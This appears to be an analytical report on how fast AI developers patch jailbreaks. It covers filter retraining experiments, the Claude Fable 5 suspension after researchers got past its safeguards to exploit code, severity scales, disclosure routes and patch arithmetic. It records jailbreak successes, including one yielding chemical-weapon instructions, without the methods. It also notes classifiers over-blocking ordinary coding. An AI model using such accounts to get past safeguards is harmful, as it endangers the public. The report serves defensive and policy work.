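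After the filter had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions that the filter hadn't seen, meant to imitate attackers who adapt an old method, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15.

Suppose an attack succeeded 60% of the time before the patch. Cutting that rate by a factor of 240 leaves 0.25% for an attacker who keeps using the original method, and cutting it by a factor of 15 leaves 4% for one who alters it. If every try has the same independent chance of success, the first attacker would need about 400 tries and the second about 25. At ten seconds a try, the first would take more than an hour and the second about four minutes. The patch might therefore delay someone who can adapt the attack by only a few minutes, though it would also give account-level monitoring more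 failed tries to detect.

The number of variants made a large difference. When the researchers trained the filter on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. Which model wrote the variants mattered less, with the strongest cutting the attack success rate by about 40% compared with the weakest. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit by generating more examples. If each variant takes ten seconds and the developer generates 50 at a time, 1,000 take a little over three minutes.

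Peng and colleagues also tested four other defences, some of which don't require training a filter. In one, a language model writes text patterns for the service to block. In another, the filter looks at the five most similar known attacks before judging a message. Text patterns reduced the success of the original strategies by a factor of more than 15 after one example, but against altered versions they did much worse than the retrained filter. A developer could still use them as a stopgap while it retrains its filter.

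The experiment can't show how long a real patch takes. The researchers assumed the developer could recognise harmful answers after sending them, which leaves out the time needed to discover the jailbreak. They also didn't report how long the retraining took. They had prepared the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the new filter and design an attack around it. The refusal rate may also look better than it would on a live service, because the harmless messages for training and testing came from the same collection.

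No later study seems to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models or timed each step. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use a similar idea. The company can add a new danger to a written list and generate training examples from it, but the published tests measure how well a finished filter resists attack, not how long it takes to build a replacement.

### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

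In June 2026, Anthropic closed a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 during a dispute with the US government.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government restricts access to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
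| 30 June | The government lifts its export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using the models, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide.

The government acted on national security grounds after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. This was worrying because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic says only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

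Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, which its classifiers normally block as a precaution. In its own tests, weaker models such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaws, and all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

If those tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker little that wasn't already available. But the tests don't show what else the same method might have unlocked. The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities, because exploit development is among the activities that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block, according to a list it published after Fable 5's return.

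Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, but the technical fix may have taken much less time. Anthropic had the new classifier ready by the time the government lifted the controls, 18 days after the directive, so the work took at most 18 days if it began when the directive arrived. Anthropic hasn't said how long it took. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, which an ordinary patch wouldn't need. Some US organisations got access to Mythos 5 four days before the controls ended, even though that model has fewer safeguards. The government was therefore also deciding who could use the models, which had little to do with how fast Anthropic could train a classifier.

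From 12 June, the suspension stopped anyone outside Anthropic from using the jailbreak. A developer can always stop a jailbreak by taking the model offline, even without understanding how the attack works. But this also cuts off every legitimate user, so few developers would do it voluntarily for a minor jailbreak.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It doesn't say how varied those cases were. If they closely resembled Amazon's examples, the results of Peng and colleagues suggest that altered versions would get through more often. With a 1% chance per try, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting at least one answer after 69 independent tries, so it also matters whether those answers are detailed enough to help. Anthropic also reports that the government's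 testers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

The patch also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign uses that its classifiers aren't intended to block. Users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Peng and colleagues avoided an increase in false alarms in their experiment by holding the refusal rate steady. Anthropic accepted more false alarms and said it would refine the classifier later, which may be a reasonable way to get a fix out quickly. The company hasn't published the size of the increase, so outsiders can't judge how much the quick fix disrupted ordinary use.

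### Deciding which jailbreaks to fix first

A developer with many jailbreak reports has to decide which to handle first. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published in July 2026, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum released a similar framework for cyber jailbreaks. Both proposals score four factors, and their highest scores have similar requirements. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the Forum's framework to CVSS, the standard rating system for software vulnerabilities.

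| Factor | Highest score on Anthropic's scale | Highest score in the Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Attacks similar to those possible with an unguarded model |
| Breadth, or scope | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Works on at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned |
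| Ease of weaponisation, or deployment | Works almost immediately and takes little skill | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | Already public, or almost as easy to find | Anyone can look it up |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it because a single answer is dangerous in itself, because the jailbreak can be combined with others, or because a fix will take a long time. The Forum adds a severity score for the first two factors to a likelihood score for the other two, and capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can go.

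A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets zero for capability gain under both systems. On Anthropic's scale, scoring stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every vulnerability scanner can find Log4Shell.

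If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0 too. That rating would suit Anthropic, which published the scale after the dispute. Gleave warns that developers who grade jailbreaks of their own models have an incentive to understate the severity, because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. He supports the shared scale but wants developers to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

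A rating can also become outdated within a day. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak can score zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, then get the full score the next day if someone posts the method online. Developers therefore need to keep checking for leaks while they work on a fix.

Neither proposal seems to set a deadline for fixing a jailbreak. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. That promise sets no time limit for confirming the severity or completing the full fix. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners also plan a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks, which could set such limits. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari mentions any response times in the Forum's framework. The Forum advises against relying on the framework while it is still collecting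 comments.

A score designed for another purpose can rank the same jailbreaks differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes one used in a bounty programme:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects covered + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, covers two of three subjects and gets answers of 80% quality, for a score of 6.95. If it affected only one vendor and one model but worked perfectly on every subject, it would score 6.65. The formula makes sense for rewarding reusable techniques, but it doesn't measure whether the answers give an attacker anything new, so it would be a poor way to decide which jailbreak needs an emergency fix.

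### Getting a report to the right people

Researchers who find a jailbreak may struggle to report it. In October 2025, Gleave's co-author Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Anyone else who found the same jailbreak could have kept using it while the email went unanswered.

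Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted into the programmes and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and some programmes were open for only a month or two. A researcher who found a jailbreak when no programme was open might have had no safe way to report it.

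Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5, run through the reporting service HackerOne, is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay and covers only cyber misuse. Gleave suspects Anthropic made it more open because of the pressure over Fable 5, not because cyber misuse is the greater danger.

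Keeping a jailbreak confidential can protect users while a developer works on a fix, since attackers can't copy a method they haven't heard about. But it can also delay fixes at other companies. If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models but is allowed to tell only one, they can't alert the other three to start on a fix. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 that could help, but only for companies that have joined it. Gleave wants the Forum to report how much its members use the agreement.

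He would also like a clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports, notify every affected company at once, and allow publication after companies have had a reasonable time to fix the problem. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, which sends reports about AI systems to the same centre. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

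Google argues that disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave disagrees, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They may be talking about different fixes. Peng and colleagues showed that retraining a filter on one example can work well. Changing how the main model behaves could take much longer, so fixes are more likely to be slow for a company that has no separate filter to retrain.

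Developers may also have legal reasons to ignore reports. Gleave cites legal scholars' warning that a record of known risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. If fear of lawsuits keeps a company from acknowledging a report, a 24-hour triage team won't speed up the patch.

### Why released weights can't be patched

A developer that has released a model's weights can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch to it. A company that hosts the model can still protect its users by installing the new version or adding its own filter, so each host has its own patch time. If 100 companies host the model and 90 update within a week, an attacker can move to one of the other ten. Hosts without their own filters depend on the safety training that came with the model. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the testing company Gray Swan, therefore wants open-weight models to have "reasonable alignment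 built in" by default, as quoted in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Released weights also affect how developers rate jailbreaks of other models. If a freely available model can already provide the same help, a jailbreak of a commercial model adds little and gets a low score for capability gain. The Forum's framework allows for this score to change over time, so a jailbreak may become less urgent to fix even though the help it provides is just as harmful as before.

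### Does closing one jailbreak make the next harder to find?

How much a patch slows the next search depends on how many other methods still work. Suppose n different methods work on a model, all equally easy to find by random search. Closing one of them changes the average search time as follows:

new search time = old search time × n ÷ (n − 1)

Among FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on Grok 4.5, 63 were universal jailbreaks. Closing one of them would raise the average number of attempts needed to find a jailbreak by less than 2%, from 15.9 to 16.1. If only two had worked, closing one would double the average, and closing the other would end the search unless the attacker came up with something new. Each patch should therefore matter more as a model becomes better defended.

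The formula treats each method as separate, but a filter trained on many variants can close a whole family at once. To make the search on Grok take about ten times as long, defenders would have to close 57 of the 63 jailbreaks, which might take only a few patches if most share the same building blocks. A new method could undo the gain just as quickly if it worked in many combinations.

Some evidence suggests that successive patches make models harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute partly credits such fixes for some developers' progress. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 within the scope of its tests. Developers had probably seen many of the public techniques that FAR.AI combined, so years of patching may have closed the easier routes. But developers also made other improvements, such as better monitors, so nobody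 can tell how much of the gain came from patches.

The testing of GPT-5.6 is less encouraging, because the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks after each round of fixes, though the searches may have taken longer each time.

OpenAI continues its automated search for jailbreaks after launch, which gives it a chance to find the next one before an attacker does. To test whether successive patches make jailbreaks harder to find, it could give the same testers the same access after each fix and publish how long each new jailbreak took. Times that rose from 3 to 6 to 12 hours would show that they do, while times that stayed at 3 hours would suggest that many other jailbreaks remained.
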